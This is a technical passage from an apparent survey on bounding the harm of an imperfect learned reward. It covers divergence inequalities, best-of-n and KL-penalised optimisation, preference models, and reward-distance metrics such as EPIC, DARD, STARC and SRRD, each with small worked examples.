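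A simpler version holds when the error has light tails, meaning that the logarithm of the exponential moment is at most σ²t²/2 for every t. Statisticians call such errors sub-Gaussian. Choosing the best t then gives

E_Q[w] − E_P[w] ≤ σ√(2KL(Q, P)).

In the example, the smallest σ that satisfies the condition is 2.69, about 8.5 times the standard deviation, because the rare overrating of 10 dominates the exponential moments. The standard deviation could be used as σ for a normal distribution, but here it would give 0.316 × 3.717 = 1.17, far below the actual gap.

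*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) applies this inequality to the learned reward. If the reward is sub-Gaussian under the reference policy, no optimiser can raise its average by more than σ√(2KL). This matches earlier experiments in which the learned reward grew roughly with √KL. If the reward has somewhat heavier tails, modelled with gamma distributions, the limit gains an extra term proportional to KL, so the same shift may raise the average reward more. If the error has heavier tails, the same shift may do more damage.

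**MMD.** A kernel k defines a set of functions, built from weighted sums Σ cᵢ k(xᵢ, ·), and a norm whose square is Σ cᵢcⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ). As Sriperumbudur and colleagues explain, the test functions of MMD are those with a norm of at most 1. Dividing the error by its kernel norm therefore makes it a test function, so the gap is at most the norm times MMD. The norm is large for errors that change sharply between outcomes that the kernel treats as similar. The table uses a Gaussian kernel with a bandwidth of 1. Raising the bandwidth to 2 increases the norm from 13.9 to 46.7 but reduces MMD only from 1.08 to 0.84, so the bound worsens to 39.1.

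The sizes are not interchangeable. Agrawal and Horel prove that the variance of a function, together with total variation, gives no bound on the gap. If outcome 4 were rarer, with a probability of one in a million, and its error were larger, at 316, the standard deviation would still be 0.316. Moving all the probability to outcome 4 would still give a total variation just below 1, but the gap would be 316. The chi-squared pair still bounds the gap, because chi-squared would rise to nearly a million.

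KL has a similar limitation. Agrawal and Horel show that it bounds the gap only if the error's exponential moments, E[exp(t · error)], are finite for all t in some interval around zero. An error with finite variance can fail this condition, in which case chi-squared bounds the gap but KL does not, however small the KL is.

### How far the optimiser moves

In each pair, the size of the error is the largest gap the error can cause per unit of distance between the distributions. For total variation, suppose an optimiser can move any 10% of the probability. The gap is largest when it moves that 10% from the outcome with the highest U − V to the outcome with the lowest, which makes the gap exactly 10% of the range of U − V. If we used a smaller measure of the error, we would underestimate this gap, and if we used a larger one, we would reject some safe objectives. The same holds for chi-squared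 when the shift is small, and the worst shift then changes each probability in proportion to P(x)(D(x) − m).

Once we know how to measure the shift, we also know how to measure the error. In the example, whether V is close to U depends on how far someone will optimise V.

Best-of-n selection makes this concrete. It draws n outcomes from the reference distribution and keeps the one that V scores highest. Mroueh proves limits on the resulting shift that hold whatever the reward is: KL is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, and chi-squared is at most (n − 1)²/(2n − 1). There is a similar formula for total variation. We can combine these limits with the sizes from the example:

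| | Best of 10 | Best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of U (reference: 0.895) | 1.92 | −1.16 |
| Actual gap in average error | 0.09 | 6.31 |
| Standard deviation × √χ² | 0.65 | 7.06 |
| σ√(2KL) | 4.50 | 9.24 |
| Range × TV | 6.97 | 9.92 |

V is a good objective for someone who picks the best of 10, since the true average more than doubles, but a bad one for someone who picks the best of 1,000, because outcome 4 then wins 63% of the time. The standard deviation reflects the first situation much better than the range does. For 1,000 draws, the three bounds are close together, and all correctly indicate that the error could matter a great deal.

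An even simpler pair, the largest probability ratio and the average absolute error, works well for small n. Best-of-n makes an outcome at most n times as likely as it is under the reference, so it can raise the average absolute error at most n-fold. That average is 0.01 under the reference, so it is at most 0.1 for best-of-10.

If we can't limit the shift, we know only that total variation is at most 1, so we have to measure the error by its range. This standard is hard to meet because, as Mroueh points out, most reward models have a linear last layer, which makes their outputs unbounded. The error then isn't guaranteed to have a finite range, and samples from the reference distribution can't establish that it does. Even the standard deviation is hard to estimate when the error is concentrated on rare outcomes. A sample of 1,000 reference outcomes has a 37% chance of missing outcome 4, and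 checking V on such a sample would reveal no error.

For best-of-n, Mroueh assumes that the learned reward is within ε of the true one everywhere. The range of the error is then at most 2ε, so the average gains in the two rewards differ by at most 2ε times the total variation distance between the best-of-n distribution and the original one.

### Penalties on behaviour and prices on errors

In practice, developers often penalise large shifts instead of forbidding them. For example, they maximise the learned reward minus a multiple of the KL divergence from the reference policy. A penalty also determines a measure of error.

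Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, prove this for reinforcement learning. Let Ω(Q) be a convex penalty on behaviour Q, and ε its weight. Their result, in the notation used here, is

max over Q of {E_Q[V] − εΩ(Q)} = min over U of {best value under U + εΩ*((V − U)/ε)}.

The left-hand side is the penalised problem that the developer solves. On the right-hand side, an imaginary adversary replaces V with another reward U to make the best achievable value as low as possible, but incurs a penalty for the change. This penalty is given by Ω*, the convex conjugate of Ω, which is the largest value of E_Q[g] − Ω(Q) over all Q, where g is the change in reward. Husain and colleagues also show that the behaviour that solves the developer's problem is optimal for the adversary's reward.

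For a KL penalty on a single choice, the matching distance from V to U is ε·log E_P[exp((V − U)/ε)], the exponential moment from the Donsker–Varadhan formula. In the four-outcome example with ε = 2, the best penalised behaviour gives outcome 4 a probability of only 1.9%, and its penalised value is 1.11. The distance from V to U is 0.28, so the true average must be at least 1.11 − 0.28 = 0.83. The actual value is 1.16. With ε = 1, outcome 4 gets 24% of the probability and the true average falls to 0.43. The distance rises to 3.14, so the guaranteed minimum falls to −1.63.

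*Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) works out the matching measures between objectives for KL and a wider family of divergences. It also describes the set of rewards for which a policy's true value is guaranteed to be at least its penalised value. For KL, this set is lopsided. The matching measure rises exponentially where V overrates an outcome, but underrating an outcome can only lower it slightly. Underrating can still make an optimiser miss a good outcome, but it cannot make the chosen behaviour worse than V predicted. The measure that matches KL is therefore not a distance in the strict sense, just as KL itself is not.

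We can also derive the penalty from the errors. *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (2023) considers an agent that knows its rewards only up to some set of possible errors and prepares for the worst of them. The worst case lowers a policy's value by the set's support function, which is the largest dot product between the policy and any error in the set. If the errors in a state form a ball of radius α, the penalty is α times the length of the vector of action probabilities. With Euclidean length, uncertainty about the rewards therefore penalizes concentrated behaviour. When there are two actions, the penalty is α for a policy that always takes the same action and 0.71α for one that chooses each half the time.

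The five inequalities are textbook duality results, and Husain and colleagues proved the penalised version for rewards. We apply these results by using the table to choose a distance between objectives based on the optimiser's expected shift. This application and the four-outcome example are our own.

### Removing differences that do not matter

Like raw squared distance, the size of U − V may be large even when V is just a rescaled copy of U. We can correct for this by replacing V with whichever positive multiple of it makes the error smallest. The first inequality in this section still applies, because it uses only the fact that V ranks Q at least as high as P, and aV gives the same ranking for any positive a. Adding a constant to V doesn't change the range, slope or standard deviation of U − V, but it does change the kernel norm, so for that norm we should also choose the constant that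 makes the error smallest.

Multiplying V by the best constant reduces the error's standard deviation to √(1 − ρ²) times the standard deviation of U, where ρ is the correlation between U and V under the reference distribution, if ρ is positive. In the example, the best multiple is 0.92V, which lowers the error's standard deviation from 0.316 to 0.308, or 37% of the standard deviation of U. Correlation under the reference distribution therefore corresponds to chi-squared. A later section examines a theorem and experiments on proxies correlated in this way.

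Judged by range, the same V is no better than an objective that gives every outcome the same number, although its correlation with U is 0.93. The range of U − aV is 5 + 5a when a is between 0 and 1, and larger when a is above 1, so it is smallest at a = 0, where V has no effect.

With many steps, P and Q become occupancy measures scaled to a total of 1, and the bounds on J grow by a factor of 1/(1 − γ). Potential shaping can also make these bounds loose. In the three-state example from the first section, the reward and its shaped version differ by 90 on the move to the stopover and by −100 on the move from there to the goal. The range of this error is 190, but the two differences cancel after discounting for every policy. The bounds in the table miss this because they allow for every distribution over steps, including ones that no policy can produce. A useful distance between reward functions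 therefore has to remove shaping before measuring the error.

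## Can an objective be turned into a distribution and compared that way?

The previous section measured the error U − V. We could instead turn U and V themselves into probability distributions and apply any of the statisticians' distances to the pair. The standard way to do this starts from the reference distribution P and multiplies each outcome's probability by an exponential of its value:

π_U(x) = P(x)·exp(βU(x)) / Z_U, with Z_U = Σ P(x)·exp(βU(x)).

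Researchers call π_U a softmax or Boltzmann policy. The positive number β controls how strongly it favours good outcomes. π_U is almost the same as P when β is near zero, and puts nearly all its probability on the best outcomes when β is large. In the four-outcome example with β = 0.5, outcome 4 has a probability of 0.013% under π_U and 1.9% under π_V.

With a penalty weight of 1/β, the same policy also solves the KL-penalised problem from the previous section, which developers use partly as protection against over-optimisation. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) gives a short proof. Substituting the definition of π_U shows that, for any behaviour Q,

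E_Q[U] − KL(Q, P)/β = (log Z_U − KL(Q, π_U))/β.

Since Z_U doesn't depend on Q, the best choice is Q = π_U, which makes the last KL term zero. The formula also gives the loss from any other choice. Someone who follows π_V when the true objective is U loses exactly KL(π_V, π_U)/β in penalised value, which is 0.15 in the example with β = 0.5.

We can also go back from the policy to the objective. As Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, point out, taking logarithms gives

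U(x) = (1/β)·log(π_U(x)/P(x)) + a constant.

Adding a constant to U multiplies every term by the same factor, which Z_U cancels. So the policy determines the objective up to an additive constant, as long as we know P and β.

### What the distances become

Dividing one softmax policy by the other removes the reference distribution, so log(π_V(x)/π_U(x)) is just β(V(x) − U(x)) plus a constant. The spread of this log-ratio, its largest value minus its smallest, is Hilbert's projective distance H. For two softmax policies,

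H(π_U, π_V) = β × the range of U − V.

*Taming Softmax at the Limits of Muon* (Somasundaram, Guille-Escuret and colleagues, 2026) uses this distance to limit how far one training update can change a network's output probabilities, and describes it as the largest change in the odds between any two outcomes. Total variation is at most tanh(H/4). In the example with β = 1, H is 10, so the limit is 0.987, while the actual total variation is only 0.24. With a different reference, total variation can reach the limit: if π_U gave outcome 4 a probability of 0.7%, π_V would give it 99.3%. The range of the error therefore determines the largest total variation that any reference could produce.

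Cohen and Fausti (2023), in *Hyperbolic contractivity and the Hilbert metric on probability measures*, prove that convergence in Hilbert's distance implies convergence in total variation, in Wasserstein distance and in every f-divergence. Hilbert's distance is infinite when one distribution gives an outcome zero probability and the other doesn't. This can't happen with softmax policies that share a reference and have finite values on a finite set of outcomes.

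KL leads to a different measure of the error. Let w = V − U, and take all averages under π_U. Then

KL(π_U, π_V) = log E[exp(β(w − E[w]))].

This is the exponential moment from the previous section, now under π_U instead of P. If βw varies little, expanding the exponential gives

KL(π_U, π_V) ≈ (β²/2) × the variance of U − V.

The same approximation holds for the other direction of KL, and if β is small enough, the variance under π_U is close to the variance under P. In the example with β = 0.01, the approximation gives 0.0000048 and the exact value is 0.0000050. With β = 0.5, the approximation is too small by a factor of 11, because βw is 5 on outcome 4. For larger errors, *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026) interpolates between the two rewards and bounds the loss in penalised value by the mean squared error under the softmax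 policy for some intermediate reward.

The direct route thus leads back to two measures from the previous section, the range and the standard deviation.

When a task has many steps, the softmax applies to the values of the actions in each state instead of to single-step rewards. *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (2026) proves that the loss in penalised value is then 1/β times a sum of KL divergences, one for each step. Each compares the policy in use with the true objective's softmax policy, in the states that the policy in use reaches.

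Potential shaping doesn't affect this version, because it adds the same constant to every action's value in a state, and that constant cancels in the softmax. In the three-state example, with β = 1 and a reference that chooses each route half the time, the softmax policy takes the stopover with probability 62% under both the original and the shaped reward. But finding the policies requires solving the penalised problem for both objectives, which is the kind of computation that a distance was meant to avoid.

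### The scale and β both matter

Multiplying the objective by a positive number changes the softmax policy. Doubling U has the same effect as doubling β, so U and 2U give different policies even though they rank all distributions the same way. The table compares this harmless change with the error in V, which ranks the worst outcome highest.

| β | KL(π_2U, π_U) | KL(π_V, π_U) | TV(π_V, π_U) |
|---|---|---|---|
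| 0.1 | 0.0035 | 0.0007 | 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 0.068 | 0.076 | 0.019 |
| 1 | 0.13 | 2.1 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 15.5 | 0.98 |

With β = 0.1, 2U is five times as far from U as V is, measured by KL. This correctly describes how the penalised policies behave, since π_V hardly ever chooses outcome 4 at that β, but it would mislead anyone who might later optimise V harder. We could correct for V's scale by replacing V with the positive multiple whose policy is closest to π_U, but we would still have to choose β.

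As β grows, softmax policies put nearly all their probability on the top outcomes, so the total variation between them barely reflects disagreements about the others. In the first section's example with A, B and C, suppose the true utilities are 2, 1 and 0, the learned ones are 2, 0 and 1, and the reference is uniform. The total variation is 0.15 with β = 1 and 0.00005 with β = 10, although the disagreement about B and C still matters if A becomes unavailable. Hilbert's distance still reflects that disagreement, but dividing the distance by β just gives the range of U − V, which we could have calculated without any policies.

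Near-ties cause the opposite problem. If two outcomes are worth 1 and 0.99, and the learned objective swaps these values, the true loss is only about 0.01. With β = 1,000 and equal reference probabilities, however, the total variation is 0.9999. KL is about 10, but KL/β is again about 0.01, because it measures the loss in penalised value. On a finite set of outcomes, the penalty vanishes as β grows, so KL/β approaches ordinary regret whenever each objective has a single best outcome, which makes it easier to interpret than KL itself.

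Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits*, show how strongly β affects the loss when rewards must be learned by trial and error. They study repeated choices among K actions with a KL penalty. If the penalty is strong, confusing two reward functions that differ by Δ causes a loss proportional to βΔ² per round, but if it is weak, the loss is proportional to Δ. As the penalty weakens, the smallest achievable total loss over T rounds changes from βK·log T to √(KT), apart from logarithmic factors.

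A softmax policy may also fail to exist. *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (johnswentworth, 2021) represents a utility function by probabilities proportional to exp(αu), with a different distribution for each positive α. If u is the number of paperclips, with no upper limit, these weights sum to infinity and so can't be normalized into probabilities. Multiplying them by a reference distribution fixes this only if its tail shrinks fast enough. Otherwise KL and total variation are undefined, but Hilbert's distance still works because it uses only the ratios of the weights, not their total.

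### Comparing objectives through preferences

People who train reward models usually have comparisons between answers instead of numerical scores. The Bradley–Terry model, from 1952, turns an objective into the probability that one answer beats another:

P(x beats y) = σ(U(x) − U(y)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

This is the softmax policy for a choice between two answers with equal reference probabilities and β = 1. The usual training loss for a reward model V is −log σ(V(winner) − V(loser)). If x beats y with true probability p, and the model's probability is q, the average loss on this pair is

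−p·log q − (1 − p)·log(1 − q) = KL(p, q) + the entropy of p.

The entropy does not depend on V, so minimising the loss means minimising a KL divergence. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) use this identity in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* to write the loss over a whole dataset as a sum of such divergences, with each pair weighted by how often people compared it.

Constants cancel again, and they can differ between prompts because people only compare answers to the same prompt. Rafailov and colleagues show that adding these constants affects neither the preference probabilities nor the best policy under a KL penalty. The scale does matter, and here it has a meaning, since a gap of 1 means that the better answer wins 73% of the time. But this unit reflects how consistently people choose, which may have little to do with how much the choice matters.

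The probabilities also saturate. A score gap of 5 gives the better answer a 0.9933 chance of winning, and a gap of 10 gives it 0.99995. If the true gap is 5 and the model's is 0, the divergence is 0.65. If the true gap is 10 and the model's is 5, the error is just as large but the divergence is 0.006, about a hundred times smaller. Training therefore does little to correct errors in large gaps. (Accuracy benchmarks ignore the size of the gap altogether.)

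An optimiser can still be very sensitive to these gaps. Suppose the better answer has a reference probability of 0.001. With β = 1, the softmax policy chooses it 13% of the time if the gap is 5 and 96% of the time if the gap is 10.

Rare outcomes make this worse. If we draw pairs from the reference distribution in the four-outcome example, only 0.2% of them compare outcome 4 with another outcome. V gets all of those comparisons badly wrong, but its average loss is only 0.012 above the minimum. 2U ranks every outcome correctly, yet its average loss is 0.066 above the minimum.

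Gopalan and colleagues show that the choice of pairs can even determine which answer the model ranks highest. They study direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced. DPO trains a language model directly on the comparisons and treats β⁻¹·log(π/P) as its reward. In their example, three answers have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, but the model can only represent rewards close to the form (α, −α, 0). If nearly all the comparisons are between the first and third answers, the best fit makes α positive. The model then ranks the second answer, the best one, last, and its average true reward is lower than the original model's. This happens even with unlimited, noise-free data on the preference probabilities. When no available reward fits exactly, the "closest" one depends on which pairs people compared.

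### From weak to strong

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* compares several measures of this kind on the same problem. An observer sees a learner's actions but not the rewards, and must estimate the learner's reward function in every round. The paper's weakest measure is best-response distance, the true reward lost by taking the action that the estimate ranks first. KL divergence between softmax policies is stronger, and norms, such as the largest error in any reward, are the strongest.

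The results depend on how the learner behaves. A no-regret learner's average loss per round goes to zero. A Boltzmann learner follows a softmax policy based on reward estimates that gradually become correct. The table shows whether the observer's average error can also go to zero.

| Measure of error | No-regret learner | Boltzmann learner |
|---|---|---|
| Best-response distance | Proved | Conjectured |
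| KL between softmax policies | Impossible | Conjectured |
| Largest error in any reward | Impossible | Proved |

For a no-regret learner, the observer can assume that the learner's last action is the best one. The observer's total loss is then at most 1 more than the learner's. But no stronger result is possible. A learner that always takes the first action behaves optimally whether only that action has a reward or all actions have the same reward, so the observer can't tell from its behaviour which is true.

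A Boltzmann learner reveals more because it sometimes takes inferior actions, at rates that depend on their rewards. The observer can estimate each action's reward, up to a constant, by dividing the logarithm of the action's frequency by β. The proved bound gets worse when some actions are rare. It also implies a bound on KL, since the range of the error is at most twice the largest error. The conjectured KL bound, which would not get worse for rare actions, remains open.

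The paper also states that a bound on total KL gives a bound of the same order on best-response distance. Its proof supports only a weaker, square-root relationship, in which a small KL still guarantees a small loss but the loss can be much larger than the KL. For example, two actions might have true rewards of 0.1 and 0, while the estimate ranks the second very slightly higher. With β = 1, the KL between the softmax policies is only about 0.00125 per round, but the observer picks the second action and loses 0.1 per round.

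All the estimates from a Boltzmann learner assume that the observer knows β. A learner with twice the rewards and half the β would behave exactly the same way, so the observer cannot infer the scale of the rewards from behaviour alone.

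## Which distances between reward functions have been proposed, and how do they work?

Comparing softmax policies removes potential shaping, but only after someone has solved the penalised problem for both objectives, and it leaves the scale in place. Since 2020, researchers have designed distances that remove both from the reward functions themselves. The calculation has three steps:

1. Canonicalise: replace R with c(R), a standard representative of all the rewards that differ from it only in ways that do not matter.
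2. Normalise: divide c(R) by its size, n(c(R)), which removes the scale.
3. Measure: take an ordinary distance m between the two results.

In one formula,

d(R₁, R₂) = m( c(R₁)/n(c(R₁)), c(R₂)/n(c(R₂)) ).

Jenner, Skalse and Gleave (2022) defined a general class of such distances in *A General Framework for Reward Function Distances*, and Skalse and colleagues developed the version above. Most of the difficulty is in the first step, where the four main proposals differ.

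| Distance | Removes, besides scale | Needs |
|---|---|---|
| EPIC (2020) | Shaping | Rewards for every combination of state, action and next state |
| DARD (2022) | Shaping | A model of the environment's transitions |
| STARC (2023) | Shaping and next-state redistribution | Sampled transitions and the values of a fixed policy |
| SRRD (2025) | Shaping | Recorded transitions and their rewards |

### A two-state example

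An agent is in state x or state y. At each step it can stay or go to the other state, and it gets a reward of 1 whenever it ends the step in y. If we list the moves in the order x stay, x go, y stay, y go, the reward is R = (0, 1, 1, 0).

With γ = 0.5, Φ(x) = 0 and Φ(y) = 4, shaping adds 0 for staying in x, γΦ(y) = 2 for going from x to y, 2 − 4 = −2 for staying in y, and −4 for going from y to x. The shaped reward is (0, 3, −1, −4). It ranks all policies as R does, but its raw distance from R is √(0 + 4 + 4 + 16) = 4.90.

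An "arrival reward" of (0, 1, 0, 0) is given only for moving from x to y. An agent that maximises it moves back and forth between x and y forever, while an agent that maximises R stays in y. Yet the raw distance between the two rewards is only 1.

### EPIC: averaging over all states

Gleave and colleagues call their distance EPIC, for equivalent-policy invariant comparison. To canonicalise a reward, we choose a distribution over states and another over actions. We draw S and S′ independently from the first and A from the second, and compute

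C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)].

If M(s) stands for E[R(s, A, S′)], the average reward for leaving s, the formula adds γM(s′) − M(s) and subtracts a constant. The added term is potential shaping with M as the potential.

It works because any shaping of R also shows up in M. Shaping with Φ subtracts Φ(s) from every reward for leaving s, so it also lowers M(s) by Φ(s), apart from a constant that is the same for all states. Subtracting M(s) cancels the −Φ(s) in the shaped reward, adding γM(s′) cancels the γΦ(s′), and the last term cancels the constants.

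In the example, we give every combination of state, action and next state the reward for moving between those two states, even if the action could not cause that move. With uniform distributions, M is 0.5 in both states under R, so the canonical reward is R − 0.5, or (−0.5, 0.5, 0.5, −0.5). Under the shaped reward, M(x) = 1.5, M(y) = −2.5 and their average is −0.5. The canonical reward for going from x to y is then 3 − 1.25 − 1.5 + 0.25 = 0.5, the same as under R. The canonical rewards for the other three moves also match.

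EPIC combines the last two steps in the Pearson distance,

√((1 − ρ)/2),

where ρ is the correlation between the two canonical rewards over some distribution of transitions, the coverage distribution. Correlation ignores scale and constant shifts. If both canonical rewards have mean zero, we can get the same number by dividing each by its root mean square and then taking half the root mean square of their difference. With equal weight on the four moves, we get:

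| Reward compared with R | Raw distance | EPIC distance |
|---|---|---|
| Shaped R: (0, 3, −1, −4) | 4.90 | 0 |
| Arrival reward: (0, 1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.53 |
| Reward for every change of state: (0, 1, 0, 1) | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| −R: (0, −1, −1, 0) | 2.83 | 1 |

The EPIC distance has a maximum of 1, for opposite rewards. Uncorrelated rewards are 0.71 apart, so a distance of 0.6 is closer to "unrelated" than to "similar".

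Gleave and colleagues also tried two alternatives. Episode return correlation (ERC) correlates the total rewards of whole episodes, without canonicalisation. Shaping changes each total by −Φ of the starting state, so ERC is not invariant to shaping when episodes start in different states. NPEC searches all the reward functions equivalent to the first for the one nearest to the second. It is invariant, but it is not a pseudometric, and the search makes it slow.

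EPIC needs no model of the environment, which fits its aim of giving a comparison that still holds when the dynamics change. The user has to choose the distributions, though, and Gleave and colleagues recommend broad ones, which reduce the influence of any single reward. Skalse and colleagues warn that some of EPIC's theoretical results no longer hold if the user canonicalises with one distribution and correlates with another.

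### DARD: staying close to possible transitions

Because EPIC doesn't take the dynamics into account, errors on impossible transitions can change the distance. Suppose a learned reward matches R on all four possible moves but assigns 9, instead of 1, to choosing "stay" in x and ending up in y. That transition can't happen, so the error doesn't affect any policy. But M(x) averages over all next states, including impossible ones, so the error raises it from 0.5 to 2.5. On the four possible moves, the learned reward's canonical form becomes (−2, −2, 0, 0). Its correlation with R's canonical form, (−0.5, 0.5, 0.5, −0.5), is zero, so the EPIC distance between the two rewards is 0.71, the same as for any uncorrelated pair.

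Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022) accept in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* that two such rewards "could justifiably be regarded as different" if we know nothing about the dynamics, but they object to using EPIC for rewards learned from data. A home robot never teleports across a room during training, so a learned reward for teleporting is likely to be arbitrary. EPIC uses many rewards for impossible transitions like this one, because most pairs of states in a physical environment are not one step apart.

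Their dynamics-aware reward distance (DARD) therefore uses a transition model T, which gives the probabilities of the next state:

C_T(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)],

where S′ is a state that can follow s, and S″ is a state that can follow s′. The first two terms in the expectation do the same work as in EPIC, but they average only over moves that can happen. They leave behind the potentials of S′ and S″, and the last term cancels those. DARD then takes the Pearson distance, as EPIC does.

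The transition model can be a simulator, a simple physical rule or a network trained to predict the next state. It has to predict only one step, so its errors do not build up as they would over a long simulated episode. Wulfe and colleagues take actions from an evenly spaced grid over all possible actions, because an agent in training may try any of them.

DARD works poorly when neighbouring transitions have nearly the same reward. Wulfe and colleagues give the example of a robot with short time steps and a reward equal to minus the distance to the goal. DARD compares each reward with others nearby, so the true differences almost cancel and noise in the learned reward makes up much of the result. EPIC avoids this problem by comparing each reward with rewards from across the whole state space.

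The last term, R(S′, A, S″), also causes trouble, because S″ can follow s′ but may be impossible to reach from S′. For the move from x to y in our example, staying in x gives S′ = x and staying in y gives S″ = y. The last term can then include the reward for staying in x and ending in y, which is the impossible transition with the wrong value of 9. Wulfe and colleagues acknowledge this, and argue that such transitions are at least much closer to possible ones than EPIC's are. That argument is reasonable for a robot arm, whose states one step apart are similar, but not for two states joined by a single jump.

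Skalse and colleagues criticise the same term on mathematical grounds. Potential shaping can add only a function of s′ and a matching function of s. The last term depends on s and s′ jointly, so C_T(R) need not be a shaped version of R. We therefore don't know whether C_T(R) ranks policies as R does, or whether two rewards with the same canonical form must be equivalent. Applying C_T twice can also give a different result from applying it once, which is odd for a function meant to produce a standard form.

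They also construct an environment in which impossible transitions determine the whole distance. Three states form a cycle, and both actions always move the agent to the next state. Two reward functions are zero on every possible transition. On impossible ones, the first gives 1 for action 1 and 0 for action 2, and the second gives the reverse. All policies have the same value under both reward functions, but the DARD distance between them is positive. With γ = 0.9 and uniform distributions, it is 0.998, almost the maximum.

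This example depends on correlating the canonical rewards over independently drawn states, which is how Skalse and colleagues define DARD. Wulfe and colleagues allow any coverage distribution. If that distribution contains only the cycle's possible transitions, both canonical rewards are zero on all of them and the correlation is undefined. Restricting the coverage this way would therefore prevent the misleading 0.998, but would not give the right answer of zero.

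### STARC: canonicalising with values

Skalse and colleagues base their STARC metrics (standardised reward comparison) on conditions that a canonicalisation function c should meet. The function must be linear, and c(R) must differ from R only by potential shaping and next-state redistribution. Two rewards must have the same canonical form exactly when they differ only in these ways. EPIC's canonicalisation doesn't meet these conditions because it removes only shaping. The conditions include redistribution because of the policy-ordering theorem from the first section.

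Their simplest example is value-adjusted levelling (VAL). Choose any policy π, and let V(s) be its expected discounted reward from state s under R. Then

c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)],

where S′ follows the environment's transition probabilities for action a in state s. This is how much the agent gains by taking a once and then following π, compared with following π from the start. The right-hand side averages over next states and doesn't depend on s′, so redistribution has no effect. Shaping by Φ lowers V(s) by exactly Φ(s), so the value terms cancel it.

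Suppose the policy π chooses "stay" or "go" with equal probability in the two-state example. Under R, it earns 0.5 per step on average from either state, so V is 0.5/(1 − 0.5) = 1 in both states. Under the shaped reward, V(x) is still 1, but V(y) is 1 − 4 = −3.

| Move | c(R) | c(shaped R) |
|---|---|---|
| x stay | 0 − 1 + 0.5 = −0.5 | 0 − 1 + 0.5 = −0.5 |
| x go | 1 − 1 + 0.5 = 0.5 | 3 − 1 − 1.5 = 0.5 |
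| y stay | 1 − 1 + 0.5 = 0.5 | −1 + 3 − 1.5 = 0.5 |
| y go | 0 − 1 + 0.5 = −0.5 | −4 + 3 + 0.5 = −0.5 |

The canonical forms are identical, so the distance is 0. They also match EPIC's, because we filled in the rewards for impossible moves sensibly. The learned reward with the stray 9 has this canonical form too, since no policy ever makes the move with that reward.

With this π, every canonical reward in the example has the form (−p, p, −q, q), where p measures the advantage of going over staying in x, and q measures the same in y. We can therefore draw each reward as an arrow in the plane with coordinates (p, q). Normalising gives every arrow a length of 1, so the arrows differ only in direction. The arrow for R points towards (0.5, −0.5) and the one for the arrival reward towards (0.375, 0.125), so the angle between them is 63°. Half the straight-line distance between the tips of the normalised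 arrows is 0.53, which is again the EPIC value. In larger environments, the canonical rewards fill a space with |S|(|A| − 1) dimensions, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. Skalse and colleagues show that every STARC metric is closely tied to the angle between rewards in this space.

We can also use canonical forms other than VAL. Under the ordinary Euclidean norm, each equivalence class has a unique shortest reward, which we can find by projecting R at right angles to all the harmless changes. Over the four possible moves, this sends R to (−0.6, 0.2, 0.6, −0.2), which has a length of 0.89 instead of 1. The halved distance to the arrival reward becomes 0.54 instead of 0.53. Skalse and colleagues show that shorter canonical forms give tighter bounds on regret, but the projection is hard to compute in a large environment.

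The other two steps also allow choices. We can measure the size of the canonical reward with any norm, or with the range of attainable value, max J − min J, by which Skalse and colleagues divide regret. For the final measurement, we can use any norm or a distance that stays within constant multiples of a norm. If the canonical reward is zero everywhere, we leave it at zero. This happens to both rewards on the three-state cycle, so their STARC distance is 0.

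VAL needs V and an average over next states, and we can estimate both by running π in the environment, without knowing the transition probabilities. In large environments, a network can learn V while π stays fixed. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, object that this reintroduces much of the computation that a direct comparison was supposed to avoid, because estimating values is iterative and can take about as much computation as some methods of finding a good policy. They are right about the computation, since every new reward needs its own V. But VAL never has to improve π, so a failed search for a good policy can't be mistaken for a bad reward.

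Skalse and colleagues suggest that V could come from a different environment where it is easier to compute. This still removes shaping, but it can bring back differences due to redistribution. If the stray 9 belongs to a transition that can happen in the easier environment, it changes V there and therefore changes the canonical form. Averaging each action's reward over its real next states before computing V would prevent this.

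### SRRD: when most transitions are missing

EPIC, DARD and STARC all assume that we can query the reward function, at least on transitions that could occur. Sometimes we only have a file of recorded transitions with their rewards. Nyanhongo and colleagues consider a 10 × 10 grid in which an agent moves one cell at a time in four directions. EPIC's averages range over 100 × 4 × 100 = 40,000 combinations of state, action and next state, but fewer than 400 of them can appear in the file.

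The usual estimate of EPIC's averages adds up the available rewards and divides by the number there would be if none were missing, so every missing reward counts as zero. Nyanhongo and colleagues show the effect with eight states, one action and γ = 0.5. Every reward is 1 plus random shaping, with potentials between −20 and 20. Correct canonicalisation turns all of these rewards into 0. Over 1,000 random potentials, the standard deviation of one canonical reward is 0 when no transitions are missing, 2.84 when a third are missing and 7.36 when 77% are missing.

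Dividing by the number of rewards present helps only partly. The potentials in EPIC cancel only if the average potential of the next states is the same after s, after s′ and overall. These averages can differ in a grid, because a corner cell and a central cell lead to different next states.

The sparsity resilient reward distance (SRRD) avoids this assumption by keeping track of which states follow which:

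| Set | Contents |
|---|---|
| S₁ | States that follow s′ |
| S₂ | States that follow s, without terminal states |
| S₃ | All starting states of recorded transitions |
| S₄ | States that follow S₃ |
| S₅ | States that follow S₁ |
| S₆ | States that follow S₂ |

The derivation begins with a mixture of the two older formulas. It takes the separate sets of next states from DARD, and from EPIC it takes a last term that covers the whole sample:

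R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S₁) − R(s, A, S₂) − γR(S₃, A, S₄)].

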